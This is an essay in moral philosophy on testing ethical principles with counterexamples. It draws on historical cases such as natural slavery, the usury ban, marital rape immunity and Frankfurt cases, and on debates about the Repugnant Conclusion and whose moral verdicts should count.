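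A third approach would use models trained only on text that predates the counterexample. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model trained only on English text from before 1931, and suggest testing whether such models can arrive at inventions and discoveries made after their training data ends. In ethics, one could give such a model the rule about killing one to save five and see whether it produces a counterexample like Foot's gas case of 1967. No published experiment appears to have done this.

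The available models are not ready for this test. Levine and colleagues report that later facts leaked into talkie, so it knows something about the Second World War and the division of Germany. They also used current Claude models to train it in conversation. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried harder to keep out modern material. Their model learned to answer questions from responses made almost entirely of words in the historical documents. But it got only 43% of a set of easy school science questions right, against 56% for talkie and 77% for a smaller modern model. If a model this weak failed to find Foot's case, its failure would be weak evidence that the case is hard to find.

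Models trained on old texts also pick up old morals. *ProgressGym* (2024), an earlier project that trained models on historical writing to study moral progress, reports that the models had only a limited ability to reflect how values changed. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) put survey questions about matters such as sex before marriage to models limited to particular periods. Two of the models took opposite sides on ten of twelve contested questions. A model from 1930 might therefore fail to propose a case because it would accept the principle's verdict. It could still be used to search for counterexamples if people today judged the cases it proposed.

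### From the control to the Bayes factor

Suppose a team runs its whole search on 40 flawed principles and six survive, so a flawed principle has about a 15% chance of surviving. It also runs the search on ten principles that nearly everyone accepts and wrongly refutes three, so a sound principle has a 70% chance. If the principle under test then survives, the Bayes factor is 0.70/0.15, or about 4.7. That raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.82 and a prior of 0.1 to 0.34. With only 40 flawed principles, the true survival rate could plausibly be from 6% to 30%, so the factor could be between about 2 and 12 even if the 70% is exact.

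Measuring how many flawed principles survive the whole search avoids having to assume that the searchers are independent. If ten searchers each caught 30% of the flawed control principles and their misses were independent, about 3% would survive all ten. If 15% survived instead, the formula for a shared blind spot would put b, the share of flaws that no searcher can catch, at about 0.13 for flaws like those in the controls. The result would be much the same if the searchers had a small chance of catching the hardest flaws, so adding searchers might still help a little.

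Even if a search found counterexamples to all 40 flawed principles used as controls, by the rule of three the true survival rate for flawed principles could still be as high as 7.5%. Survival could then be relied on to raise the odds that a principle is sound by a factor of only about 13. To claim a factor of 100, a team would have to catch all of about 300 flawed principles, and philosophers have probably not agreed on that many.

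The control also includes only principles that somebody has refuted, so the measured b leaves out unnoticed flaws, which matter most for an old and much-debated principle. The team could sort the controls by how long each principle lasted before people gave it up, and see whether the detection rate falls with time. But survival time may not predict detection, since in Sinha and colleagues' study neither the difficulty of the problem nor the skill of the programmer predicted which programs the models would break.

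## Moral principles that lasted centuries before being rejected

Some historical moral principles are harder controls than a research team could invent, because able people examined them for centuries and still kept them. Four examples are the principles that some people are slaves by nature, that a lender may not charge interest, that a husband cannot be guilty of raping his wife, and that a person is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In each case we can see who examined the principle, which objections they had heard, and what made people give it up.

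### Natural slavery

In *Politics*, Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. He claimed that such a person can follow someone else's reasoning but cannot reason well enough to run his own life, so he is better off with a master, as the body is better off when the soul rules it. The moral principle is that it is right to own such people.

Aristotle reports that some people thought slavery unjust because only law, not nature, makes one man a slave and another free. He adds that many jurists attacked the rule that captives in war belong to the victors, arguing that greater strength gives nobody a right to own the loser. He granted that these critics were partly right, noting that under this rule a man of the noblest birth would become a slave if captured and sold. But he concluded only that the law sometimes enslaves the wrong people.

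There are further problems in Aristotle's *Politics* for his claim that some people are slaves by nature. He admits that slaves often have the bodies of free men, so nobody can identify a natural slave by looking. Later in the book he advises masters to offer all their slaves freedom as a reward, which makes little sense if natural slaves are incapable of using it.

The best-known debate over the principle came nearly 1,900 years later. In April 1550 Charles V, who ruled Spain, halted its conquests in the Americas because he had moral doubts about them. He had a panel of more than a dozen theologians and officials hear both sides at Valladolid. According to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*, the scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda opened with a three-hour speech, in which he used Aristotle to argue that the native peoples were natural slaves and that Spain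 had a duty to make war on them. His opponent was Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar who had lived in the Americas for decades. According to History on Trial's *New Spain*, Las Casas denied that the native peoples were barbarous, opposed converting them by force and attacked Sepúlveda's sources. The panel declared no winner. According to Perlego's *Valladolid Debate*, Charles suspended new petitions for conquest only briefly.

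Las Casas argued that peoples with cities and laws were not natural slaves, but he did not attack the principle itself, and he allowed that natural slaves might exist as rare accidents of nature. Years earlier he had proposed bringing in African slaves to spare the native population, a proposal he came to regret.

Las Casas's argument could not have refuted Aristotle's principle that one may own natural slaves, even if the panel had accepted all of it. If nobody is a natural slave, the principle applies to no one and so has no counterexamples. A counterexample has to be someone who fits the description, such as a woman with a severe intellectual disability who cannot manage her own affairs. Most people today would say that she needs a guardian who acts for her benefit, and that it would still be wrong to sell her or live off her work. There were people like her in Athens and in Valladolid,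 but neither Aristotle nor Las Casas used them to test the principle.

Slavery continued to have critics during this time. Cambridge Papers' *The abolition of the slave trade* quotes the English minister Richard Baxter, who called slave-traders "fitter to be called devils than Christians". But most Christians in the early eighteenth century accepted slavery. The evangelist George Whitefield deplored the cruelty of American slave-owners while owning more than fifty slaves himself.

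An organised campaign against the slave trade began in Britain in 1787, and Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807, by which time British ships had carried about three million people into slavery. Slavery ended in most British colonies in the 1830s and in Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish it, in 1888. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown attributes the timing of the British campaign to the political and moral climate left by the American Revolution. He also argues, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, that abolition was not inevitable. Many civilisations had doubters and slave revolts, but a lasting campaign against slavery arose only once. If he is right, the principle's long survival is very weak evidence for it, since for most of that time hardly anyone made a sustained effort to overturn it.

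### Lending at interest

Medieval theologians held that a lender who asked for anything beyond what he lent was committing usury, whether the extra came to 2% or 50%. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas gave the best-known argument for this rule. He argued that we use wine by drinking it, so a merchant who sells wine cannot also charge the buyer for drinking it. We likewise use money by spending it, so a lender who wants the sum back plus a fee for its use is charging twice.

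The church discouraged people from testing the principle that usury is a sin. A council in 1179 denied Christian burial to notorious usurers, and another in 1311–12 ordered that anyone who stubbornly denied that usury was a sin be punished as a heretic. A theologian who thought he had found a counterexample therefore had reason to present it as an exception to the principle.

John Noonan, an American legal scholar who later became a judge, followed the growth of these exceptions in *The Scholastic Analysis of Usury* (1957):

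- **Loss.** A lender who suffers a loss because he has parted with the money may ask for compensation. Aquinas accepted this.
- **Late repayment.** A borrower who misses the agreed date may owe a penalty.
- **Forgone profit.** A merchant who would have traded with the money may charge for the profit he gave up. Aquinas rejected this because nobody can sell a profit he does not yet have, but later theologians came to accept it.
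- **The triple contract.** An investor could enter a partnership, insure his share against loss, and exchange his uncertain profit for a fixed 5%. Theologians allowed each of the three contracts separately, but together they amounted to a loan at interest. Johann Eck, with the backing of the Fugger banking family, defended the arrangement in a public debate at Bologna in 1515.

The exception for forgone profit weakened the ban on interest the most. It covered few lenders in a village where the rich had spare grain and no way to invest it. Once almost anyone with money could invest it, the exception covered almost every loan. Pope Benedict XIV restated the ban in 1745, along with its exceptions. Around 1830, church officials in Rome told confessors not to trouble penitents who lent at the legal rate, and the church's code of 1917 allowed legal interest.

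It is unclear whether anyone refuted the principle against usury. In 1957 Noonan stressed that the church had never withdrawn its central claim, that a loan by itself entitles the lender to nothing extra. In a 1993 essay he treated usury as a case of change in the church's moral teaching. Both descriptions fit, because the church still held the central claim but it ruled out hardly any ordinary loans.

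If a merchant in 1900 could fairly charge for the profit he gave up by lending, so could a merchant in twelfth-century Genoa, and the broad principle against charging interest was therefore false from the start. As the economy changed, such loans went from marginal to normal. The change did not affect the case the biblical authors mostly had in mind, a loan to a neighbour in distress. Many people still think it wrong to profit from a loan of that kind, and this narrower principle has outlasted the ban.

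### A husband's immunity

Sir Matthew Hale, England's chief justice in the 1670s, wrote in his *History of the Pleas of the Crown*, published in 1736, sixty years after his death, that a husband cannot be guilty of raping his wife. His reason was that by marrying she has given herself to him in this respect, "which she cannot retract". He cited no earlier case. This legal rule rests on the moral principle that agreeing to marry is agreeing for life to sex whenever the husband wants it.

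Hale discussed a case that comes close to a counterexample. In 1631 Lord Audley was executed for helping a servant rape Lady Audley. Hale approved, because he held that a wife gives her body to her husband but he may not hand her over to somebody else. So he accepted that a married woman could refuse and that forcing her was a terrible crime. If only the rapist's identity were changed, from the servant to the husband, the case would refute Hale's rule.

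John Stuart Mill objected in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that a husband could force on his wife "the lowest degradation of a human being". In 1888 two English judges, in a case about something else, doubted Hale's rule that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. From 1949 the courts made exceptions, first for a wife whom a court had released from the duty to live with her husband. Yet in 1984 most members of an official committee on criminal law still advised keeping the immunity for couples who lived together.

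Hale's rule ended with *R v R*. A wife had left her husband to live with her parents, and he forced his way into their house and tried to rape her. The trial judge refused to apply the rule, and in October 1991 the House of Lords, then the highest court, unanimously agreed that a husband has no immunity. Lord Keith reasoned that people now regarded marriage as a partnership of equals, which explains why the law could change. But anyone who now rejects the moral claim that a woman consents for life on her wedding day should say that it was already false when Hale wrote it down.

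The rule is about the wife who refuses, so everyone who defended it was already thinking of her case, and nobody had to discover it.

### The ability to do otherwise

Philosophers long assumed that a person is morally responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. Some argued that if earlier causes determined all our acts, we could never do otherwise, and so nobody would be responsible. Their opponents replied that "could have done otherwise" only means that the person would have acted differently if he had chosen to. The two sides disputed the meaning of the principle for centuries, but hardly anyone on either doubted that it was true.

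Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) attacked the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. Suppose Jones has decided for his own reasons to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones goes ahead for his original reasons. He seems responsible, but a defender of the principle can say that he could have defied the threat. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to do it and can control what he decides. Black would rather not reveal himself, so he will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it on his own, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he is as responsible as he would have been if Black had never existed.

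John Locke came close to Frankfurt's argument 279 years earlier, in 1690. He imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with somebody he has longed to see, and who gladly stays, not knowing that he could not leave. Locke used the example to show that an act can be voluntary even if the person is not free to do anything else. If he had also asked whether the man was to blame for missing an appointment that evening, he would have had most of Frankfurt's argument.

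Frankfurt's argument led many philosophers, but not all, to give up the principle. One objection concerns how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, then earlier causes determined it, and people who think being determined rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. In 1998 Alfred Mele and David Robb answered with a version of the case that needs no earlier sign, and the dispute continues. There is therefore less reason to call this principle refuted than the other three.

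| Principle | Objection or near miss already on record | When most judges gave it up | Why it had lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural slaves may be owned | Aristotle's opponents, 4th century BC | 18th–19th centuries | Judges dismissed the objections |
| A lender may not charge interest | The merchant's forgone profit, 13th century | 16th–19th centuries | The troublesome case was marginal until the economy changed |
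| A husband cannot rape his wife | The wife who refuses, known to Hale | 20th century | Judges dismissed the case |
| Responsibility requires being able to do otherwise | Locke's locked room, 1690 | After 1969, though some still hold it | Nobody had thought of the case |

Only Frankfurt's counterexample resembles the discoveries that broke SIKE. A larger search could have found it sooner, since it needs no special knowledge. A larger search would not have helped against Hale's rule, because judges already knew of the case of a wife who refused sex and did not accept it as a counterexample. If a language model had proposed that case in 1750, it would have recorded a failure every time.

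### Anderson on power and moral judgment

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues that judges dismiss good cases because people who hold unaccountable power over others find it very hard to tell what they want from what is right. Tam sets out the argument in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* before criticising it. According to the argument, when a moral belief threatens the interests of the powerful, they bend the facts or the principle to suit those interests, often without noticing.

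One of Anderson's examples is Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who opposed slavery and accepted that it violated universal rights. He proposed to free slaves over several decades, because he imagined that if they were freed all at once they would form mobs and take revenge, and that their masters could teach them to handle freedom. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson points out that when Condorcet argued for women's rights, he wanted them recognised at once. He applied the same principle to both groups but invented reasons for delay only for the slaves.

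Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, finds that in the American debate over slavery, the usual tools of moral philosophy, such as the Golden Rule, did little to change the minds of slavery's defenders. A slaveholder could accept the Golden Rule and reply that if he were unfit for freedom, he would want a kind master.

Anderson thinks that argument has to come with what she calls contention, in which people who suffer under a rule resist it in ways that stop the powerful from carrying on as usual. Contention also produces evidence. Anderson observes that slaves kept escaping to the north and that no stream of free workers went south to become slaves, which was evidence against southern writers' claim that slaves were happier than northern workers. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) compares what happened after slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. In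 all three, freed people won more freedom by contesting the terms of their work than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them.

She compares these methods to blinding in a drug trial. A blinded trial can still give the wrong answer, but it deserves more trust than one in which the doctors' hopes could affect the result.

But her evidence is narrow. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States were part of the same Atlantic system of slavery, and their abolitionists drew on many of the same ideas, so they are closer to one case than to three. Anderson also cites the American civil rights movement, which is another struggle over the treatment of black people in one of those countries. Infants and animals cannot organise a boycott, yet many countries have laws against cruelty to both, so contention by the victims cannot be necessary for every improvement.

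The four histories only partly support her account. Hale's rule fits very well, since Hale, the later judges and nearly all the legislators were men, and women had campaigned against the rule for years before five male judges ended it. Natural slavery fits too. The lending ban does not fit, because bankers and merchants did much to weaken it and profited from its end. The principle that Frankfurt attacked does not fit either, because it served no ruling group and still went almost unquestioned. Power may explain why judges dismiss a case they have heard, but people also overlook cases when they have nothing to gain.

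Tam objects that Anderson's account does not fit the British campaign against the slave trade either. Anderson requires the oppressed to take part directly and as equals, but most of the campaign's founders, petitioners and boycotters were white Britons. Black abolitionists were a small minority, though they included the former slaves Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano. Equiano's autobiography went through nine editions in his lifetime, according to Seen & Unseen.

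Tam also doubts that the British public had much to learn. The trade's defenders in Parliament mostly avoided arguing that slavery was just and talked about the economy instead. On Tam's account, Britons had long known that slavery was wrong but went along with the trade because everyone else did, and the abolitionists moved them by appealing to national honour. Tam also questions the story that opens one of Anderson's lectures, about John Newton, who had captained slave ships without moral scruples. As the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* retells it, Newton looked back in horror only once the movement had begun. Tam notes that he may have changed his mind earlier and kept quiet.

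Tam's objection is strong against the British example but weaker against the American one, where slavery's defenders did argue that black people were unfit for freedom. The objection also affects how much a principle's age should count in its favor. If most Britons privately rejected the principle behind the slave trade long before 1807, the trade's survival until then is evidence of habit and profit, not of how the principle fared with people who thought it over.

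### From past errors to present principles

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our own society is probably committing some terrible, large-scale wrong without knowing it. Almost every past society did so, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right. Many of the past wrongdoers seem to have been sincere. The Romans, he notes, congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people.

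He adds an argument that doesn't depend on history. A society can go wrong about animals, foetuses, prisoners, the world's poor or future generations, often by caring either too little or too much. Suppose we are 95% confident on each of fifteen such questions that we are not making a catastrophic mistake. If the questions are independent, the chance that we have avoided catastrophe on all fifteen is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so we are more likely than not making at least one catastrophic mistake.

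Independence matters here as much as it does for searches. If some of the fifteen mistakes exclude each other, as punishing criminals too harshly excludes punishing them too leniently, the chance of making at least one rises, to at most 75%. If they all have the same source, so that we make all of them or none, it falls to 5%. Williams considers his figures conservative because he expects a full list to be longer and some of the probabilities to be higher.

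Even if Williams is right about societies, it does not follow that a particular principle is probably false. Suppose every society holds 200 moral principles, and each independently has a 2% chance of being badly wrong. About 98% of societies will hold at least one badly wrong principle (1 − 0.98^200), although any given principle is 98% likely to be fine. The history of error that alarms Williams is therefore compatible with a high prior for each principle we hold. To lower that prior, we would need to know what share of old principles failed.

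Nobody knows what share of long-lasting moral principles are eventually rejected, partly because people remember the rejected ones more than those still accepted. Histories of ethics discuss natural slavery because it was rejected. The rule that a judge should hear both sides before deciding is at least as old, since Athenian jurors swore to follow it, but it gets little attention because people still accept it. Nearly everyone still accepts the Ten Commandments' prohibitions on murder, theft and false witness, but the last commandment lists a neighbour's slaves among the things one must not covet, next to his ox and donkey. The Commandments are also a biased sample, since they are famous partly because they lasted. A fairer test would take every rule in, say, a thirteenth-century handbook for confessors and check how many we still accept, just as NIST's competition fixed its candidates before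 anyone knew which would last.

Such a count would make the old rules look more durable than they are, because many of them, like the rule against killing, survive only as rough guides with exceptions. It would also measure which principles people stopped believing, not which were false, and a society can abandon a true principle because it has become inconvenient. Williams raises this possibility about marriage vows. More than 800,000 American couples a year divorce after solemnly promising to stay together until death, and if keeping faith matters as much as avoiding harm, that might be a catastrophe. Few people believe this, but their disbelief doesn't show that it is false.

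Calling a change progress has the same problem, because we judge the old principle by the verdicts that replaced it. A reader commenting on a blog post, also called *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, concludes that people in a hundred years may condemn us but that there is "no one true reference frame" from which to judge. Someone who accepts this has no past errors to generalise from and cannot say that abolishing slavery corrected a mistake.

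Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, avoids the problem by judging the process that changed people's minds instead of the result. If people changed their minds because they had corrected a bias or seen how a new arrangement worked, we have some reason to call the change progress. In *Interview by Simon Cushing* (Anderson, 2014), Cushing points out that the American gun lobby also uses the abolitionists' methods. Anderson agrees that social movements are not progressive in themselves, and suggests asking whether a movement speaks truth to power. That does not always help, since each side in the dispute over abortion believes it is defending the powerless.

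Her method also seems to assume part of the answer. Counting the slaves' resistance as evidence against slavery assumes that their refusal matters morally, which Aristotle would have denied. But some of the evidence works without that assumption. Aristotle and Sepúlveda claimed that the people they called natural slaves could not govern themselves. Freed people who ran farms, armies and, in Haiti, a state showed that this was false of them, and a defender of natural slavery had to care about that by his own standards. Such a fact is much harder to find against Hale's rule, which made no checkable prediction about wives.

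A common reply to Williams is that our ancestors erred because they lacked information we now have. Nicholas Beckstead, a philosopher whose thesis contains an argument like Williams's, answers that people mostly reach moral judgments by emotion and find the reasons afterwards, so extra information changes less than one would hope. *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics* (Sevilla, 2019) also reports the conclusion that if verdicts on cases are often biased, a few counterexamples are weaker evidence against a moral theory than philosophers suppose. Such bias would also make a principle's survival weaker evidence in its favor.

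People who trust today's judges more than Hale's need to explain why. *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* illustrates this with a woman who thinks a stick in an aquarium is bent. If one other person disagrees, she can assume that person made a mistake. If 10,000 people with normal eyesight disagree, she can no longer defend her belief by saying that eyesight is reliable, because theirs is as good as hers. She needs to find something that went wrong for them and not for her. In the same way, we cannot defend our moral views by citing human reason alone, since people who accepted slavery had reason too.

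We can give such an account for some principles. Married women can now vote, sit as judges and bring charges, so a modern equivalent of Hale's rule would meet objections from the people it harms. The account fails for principles about beings who still cannot object, such as pigs under a principle that permits factory farming, or people not yet born under one that lets us use up resources. The induction from past errors is therefore much stronger against these principles than against one about promises between equals, even if they have all survived the same number of searches.

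Williams proposes that societies treat moral inquiry as urgent and stay flexible, with resources in reserve, so that they can change course quickly once they find a mistake. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) replies sceptically that if we may be wrong in every direction, these remedies are risky too. Open debate may spread errors that people are already prone to, and a society that is easy to reform is also easy for fanatics to take over, which is one reason for putting some values in constitutions that are hard to amend.

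That is a fair objection to flexibility, but a much weaker one to inquiry, because people can look for counterexamples without committing to act on them. If England had paid a dozen people, half of them wives, to look for counterexamples to Hale's rule in 1750, and the rule had been sound, the country would have lost only their wages.

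## What makes a verdict on a case count against a principle

A case alone does not refute a principle, so a dozen people looking for counterexamples to Hale's rule would have needed somebody to decide whether their cases counted. Hale could have insisted, without contradicting himself, that a husband does not wrong his wife when she refuses him and he forces her. Cephalus might have defended his own principle in the same way. If defenders may always reject the verdict on a case, no principle ever fails, but if they never may, one widespread mistake is enough to make people reject a true principle.

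### When a theory may outweigh a verdict

Weatherson compares ethics with the theory of knowledge. Many philosophers once thought that to know something is to believe it truly and with good reason. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described counterexamples. In one, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good reason for it, yet most philosophers deny that he knows it. Epistemologists took such cases to refute the theory, whereas ethicists rarely take the equally strong intuitions against utilitarianism to refute it. Weatherson thinks the ethicists' practice is better.

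His reason is that intuitions are sometimes plainly wrong; slavery, he notes, seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years. He therefore asks four questions about a theory: how many intuitions it contradicts and how strong they are, whether it has unacceptable general consequences, whether it explains its subject in terms that matter elsewhere, and whether it is simple. A theory that contradicts many strong intuitions can still be the best available. People used to class whales as fish because whales live in water, and they would have seen whales as a serious counterexample to a theory that excluded them.

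Weatherson allows a theory to be "reformist" but not "revolutionary", so one that contradicts nearly all our intuitions is false. A defender also does much better if he can explain why the mistaken verdict is tempting. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong might say that we admire the motive of the man who lies to the murderer and confuse the motive with the act. Critics can then examine that explanation, which they can't do if the defender merely rejects the verdict.

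Peter Klein suggested that epistemologists could reply that Gettier's cases show the justified true belief theory of knowledge groups two unrelated things together. Some beliefs are in some sense justified because they are true, and others are both justified and true only by coincidence. If so, the theory is less simple than it looked. Weatherson finds this argument compelling at first sight and thinks it shows how philosophers should use counterexamples. Similarly, a promise extracted at gunpoint counts against the principle that one must keep one's promises, because it suggests that "promise" covers two things with little in common.

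Weatherson's argument faces a second difficulty when applied to ethics. It rests on a theory of meaning, adapted from the philosopher David Lewis, on which a word refers to the simplest and most natural property that fits most of our use of it. That is plausible for "fish", but it is less clear why the simplest account of when killing is wrong should be the most likely to be correct, and a particularist like Dancy would deny that it is.

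Even if simplicity favours a principle, it should count only once. A Bayesian would include it in the prior. If the judges also dismiss apparent counterexamples because the principle is simple, its survival is partly a result of its simplicity, and treating that survival as further evidence counts simplicity twice.

### Either the principle or the judge is wrong

Mizrahi, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, argues more generally that a moral or philosophical counterexample shows only that either the theory is false or judging imaginary cases is a bad way to find out about the subject. He compares this to an objection to Copernicus. Opponents said that if the earth went round the sun, the stars should appear to shift during the year, and nobody saw them shift. They wrongly assumed that the stars were close enough for the naked eye to detect the movement. They could properly conclude only that either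 Copernicus or their assumption was mistaken.

Galileo had to convince people that his telescope was trustworthy before Jupiter's moons could count against Ptolemy's astronomy. Mizrahi says philosophers have not done the same for their intuitions. Saul Kripke wrote that he could hardly imagine more conclusive evidence for anything than its being intuitive. Mizrahi answers that even if intuition is the best method we have, it may still be a bad one.

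His logic is correct, but it applies to every test. A positive blood test shows only that either the patient has the disease or the test went wrong, so doctors find out how often the test goes wrong. Knowing that either the principle or the verdict is mistaken doesn't tell us which is more likely to be wrong.

Doubts about verdicts also weaken the principles they seem to protect. We believe a principle largely because it gives the right answers in cases where we feel sure. If someone defends the rule against lying by distrusting all verdicts on cases, he loses that support. He also can't count the rule's survival as evidence for it, because judges who can't recognise a counterexample will accept a false principle as readily as a true one.

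In *The Counterexample Method and Armchair Philosophy*, Pourghannad and Hosseini argue that a verdict counts against a theory only if the critic and the theorist mean the same thing by their words. They take widespread disagreement about cases as a sign that the two mean different things. This seems wrong about ethics. Kant thought one should tell the truth to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is, and Constant thought one needn't. They could not both have been right about what to do, whatever each meant by "wrong". Weatherson borrows an example from Robert Cummins: if a child says it isn't fair for girls to get as much as boys, we should suspect his politics rather than his understanding of the word "fair".

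Cummins also argued that nobody can check intuition the way people checked the telescope, by pointing it at distant mountains and then walking up to them. Ernest Sosa replied that nobody can check perception as a whole either. Weatherson thinks perception is still better off, since we can check sight against touch, and it is hard to see how we could do the same with intuitions. But verdicts on different cases can at least contradict each other, and when they do, we know one is mistaken.

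### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known example comes from population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Derek Parfit considered the principle that, other things being equal, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of whatever makes life worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* reports that he called this the Impersonal Total Principle. The principle is the core of total utilitarianism.

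In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit pointed out that, according to the principle, any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives is worse than some much larger imaginable population whose members' lives are barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In a later paper he compared a million people at well-being level 1,000 with a hundred billion at level 1, where zero is the level at which life stops being worth living. The second population has a hundred times as much total well-being, so the principle ranks it higher.

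Parfit rejected the principle because he found this verdict so implausible, and for decades many specialists required an acceptable theory to avoid it. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers jointly rejected that requirement, writing that a theory's implying the conclusion is "not sufficient to conclude that the approach is inadequate". They took no position on whether the conclusion is true or whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour. The signatories are not a representative sample, since people who disagreed would not have signed.

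The signatories give different reasons. Some distrust the intuition, because people cannot grasp very large numbers, tend to imagine themselves in one of the populations, and may picture a life barely worth living as a bad life. Others think the enormous population could never exist, or that nobody has said clearly enough what a life worth living is. One signatory, Tännsjö, believes the conclusion is true, and writes in *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020) that he is annoyed by the slander it has suffered.

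In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit answered the point about large numbers. Even if we cannot picture billions of lives, he wrote, we understand the belief that no number of such lives would be better than many very good ones. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't address the worry that people picture the lives wrongly. Parfit tried to address that by asking readers to imagine much simpler beings, with nothing bad in their lives and very little good.

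The strongest reason to doubt the verdict is that it conflicts with others that seem just as secure. Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, lists the claims involved, and an example shows how they collide:

1. Ten billion people live at level 100. Add another ten billion at level 50, without affecting the first group. The extra people have lives well worth living, so this does not seem to make things worse.
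2. Now suppose instead that all twenty billion live at level 80. This outcome is more equal, and the average is higher (80 against 75), so it seems better.
3. If the first change makes things no worse and the second makes them better, twenty billion people at level 80 are better than ten billion at level 100.
4. Repeat this nineteen more times, doubling the population and cutting the level by a fifth each time. About ten quadrillion people now live at level 1.2, and each step was an improvement.

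Most people accept steps 1 and 2 and the reasoning in step 3 but reject the result, so they are wrong somewhere. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, cite formal proofs that nobody can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without giving something else up. Some theories avoid it by making each extra life count for less as the population grows. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, find that these theories have other implications that critics of the Repugnant Conclusion should also find repugnant.

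Parfit responded by questioning step 3. He thought that many comparisons of value are imprecise, so "not worse than" does not carry over from one comparison to the next. For example, being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, even though the first writer's career is worse than the second's. If populations are like careers in this respect, each step can be acceptable and the end result still worse than the start.

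In a paper published in 2017, Parfit admitted that he had been mistaken to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions were implausible. He kept his verdict, but by then he thought that a verdict needed an explanation of why it was correct. He proposed that an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total and better in another way if it benefits each person more, and argued that the second can outweigh the first. This view ranks the million people above the hundred billion. Weatherson similarly thinks that a defender who rejects a verdict should explain why it is tempting.

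So the Impersonal Total Principle survives the case by Tännsjö's judgment but not by Parfit's in 1984, and Zuber and colleagues' position leaves the question open. All of them knew and understood the case.

### Whose verdicts should count

In his 1951 article "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics", John Rawls described competent judges as people who have ordinary intelligence and knowledge, consider reasons on both sides, know their own prejudices and can imagine other people's interests. He counted a verdict only if the judge had nothing to gain or fear from it, had looked into the facts, felt sure, and had not reached it by consciously applying a moral principle. Real people can meet these conditions, and defenders and critics of a principle could agree on a panel of such judges before seeing any verdicts. The condition against applying principles would exclude Kant's verdict on the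 murderer at the door, because he got it from the principle under attack.

However, Rawls also excluded hypothetical cases, which would rule out trolley cases, the Repugnant Conclusion and most other counterexamples. His conditions do not protect against errors that a whole society shares, since many men in Hale's time who seemed thoughtful and unprejudiced would have qualified.

In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed a much more demanding standard. His ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine every experience, has no personal interests or passions at stake, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. For Firth, an act is wrong if any such observer would disapprove of it. This observer would not underestimate ten quadrillion lives for lack of imagination. But we have no ideal observers to consult, and Richard Brandt soon objected that two of them might still disagree.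 The description is more useful for identifying defects in actual judges, such as ignorance of what an act does to its victim.

Philosophers often regard themselves as the obvious experts on moral cases. They are used to noticing when a story includes a hidden assumption or falls outside the principle's scope, and this surely helps with complicated cases. Mizrahi answers that research on experts in other fields often finds that they decide no more accurately than other people. Philosophers also read the same books, and some have spent careers defending the theory being tested. Psychologists have tested whether training improves moral verdicts, but the history of the Repugnant Conclusion shows that training doesn't produce agreement.

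Members of the general public have no theory to defend, and they use moral words competently. If a true principle is one that matches the verdicts people would reach on reflection, the public's reflective verdicts are the relevant ones. A large sample cancels out individual slips but not mistakes that most people make, such as accepting slavery. People who answer a survey question in twenty seconds have also had little time to reflect.

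A different approach is to ask the people whom the principle affects. *Situating Moral Justification* (Jaggar and Tobin 2013) sets four conditions for a method of settling disputes between people of unequal power. The people involved must find the method's authority plausible, they must be able to take part, nobody may abuse power or vulnerability, and the people involved must be able to act on what the method recommends. Abuse includes ridicule, selective evidence and insisting on a style of argument in which others have no practice. The courts that kept Hale's rule for more than two centuries fail at least the second condition, since for most of that time no woman could sit as a judge. Wives also knew facts about the rule's effects that the judges did not, and, if Anderson is right about power, the judges were badly placed to learn them.

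The objection is that affected people have a stake in the answer, and Rawls's conditions exclude judges who do. A ban on interest affects both borrowers and lenders, who may judge it in opposite ways. Some affected people cannot judge at all, and in the Repugnant Conclusion most of them would never exist if the smaller population existed instead. Jaggar and Tobin reject the search for any single privileged point of view, and they do not claim that the affected are always right.

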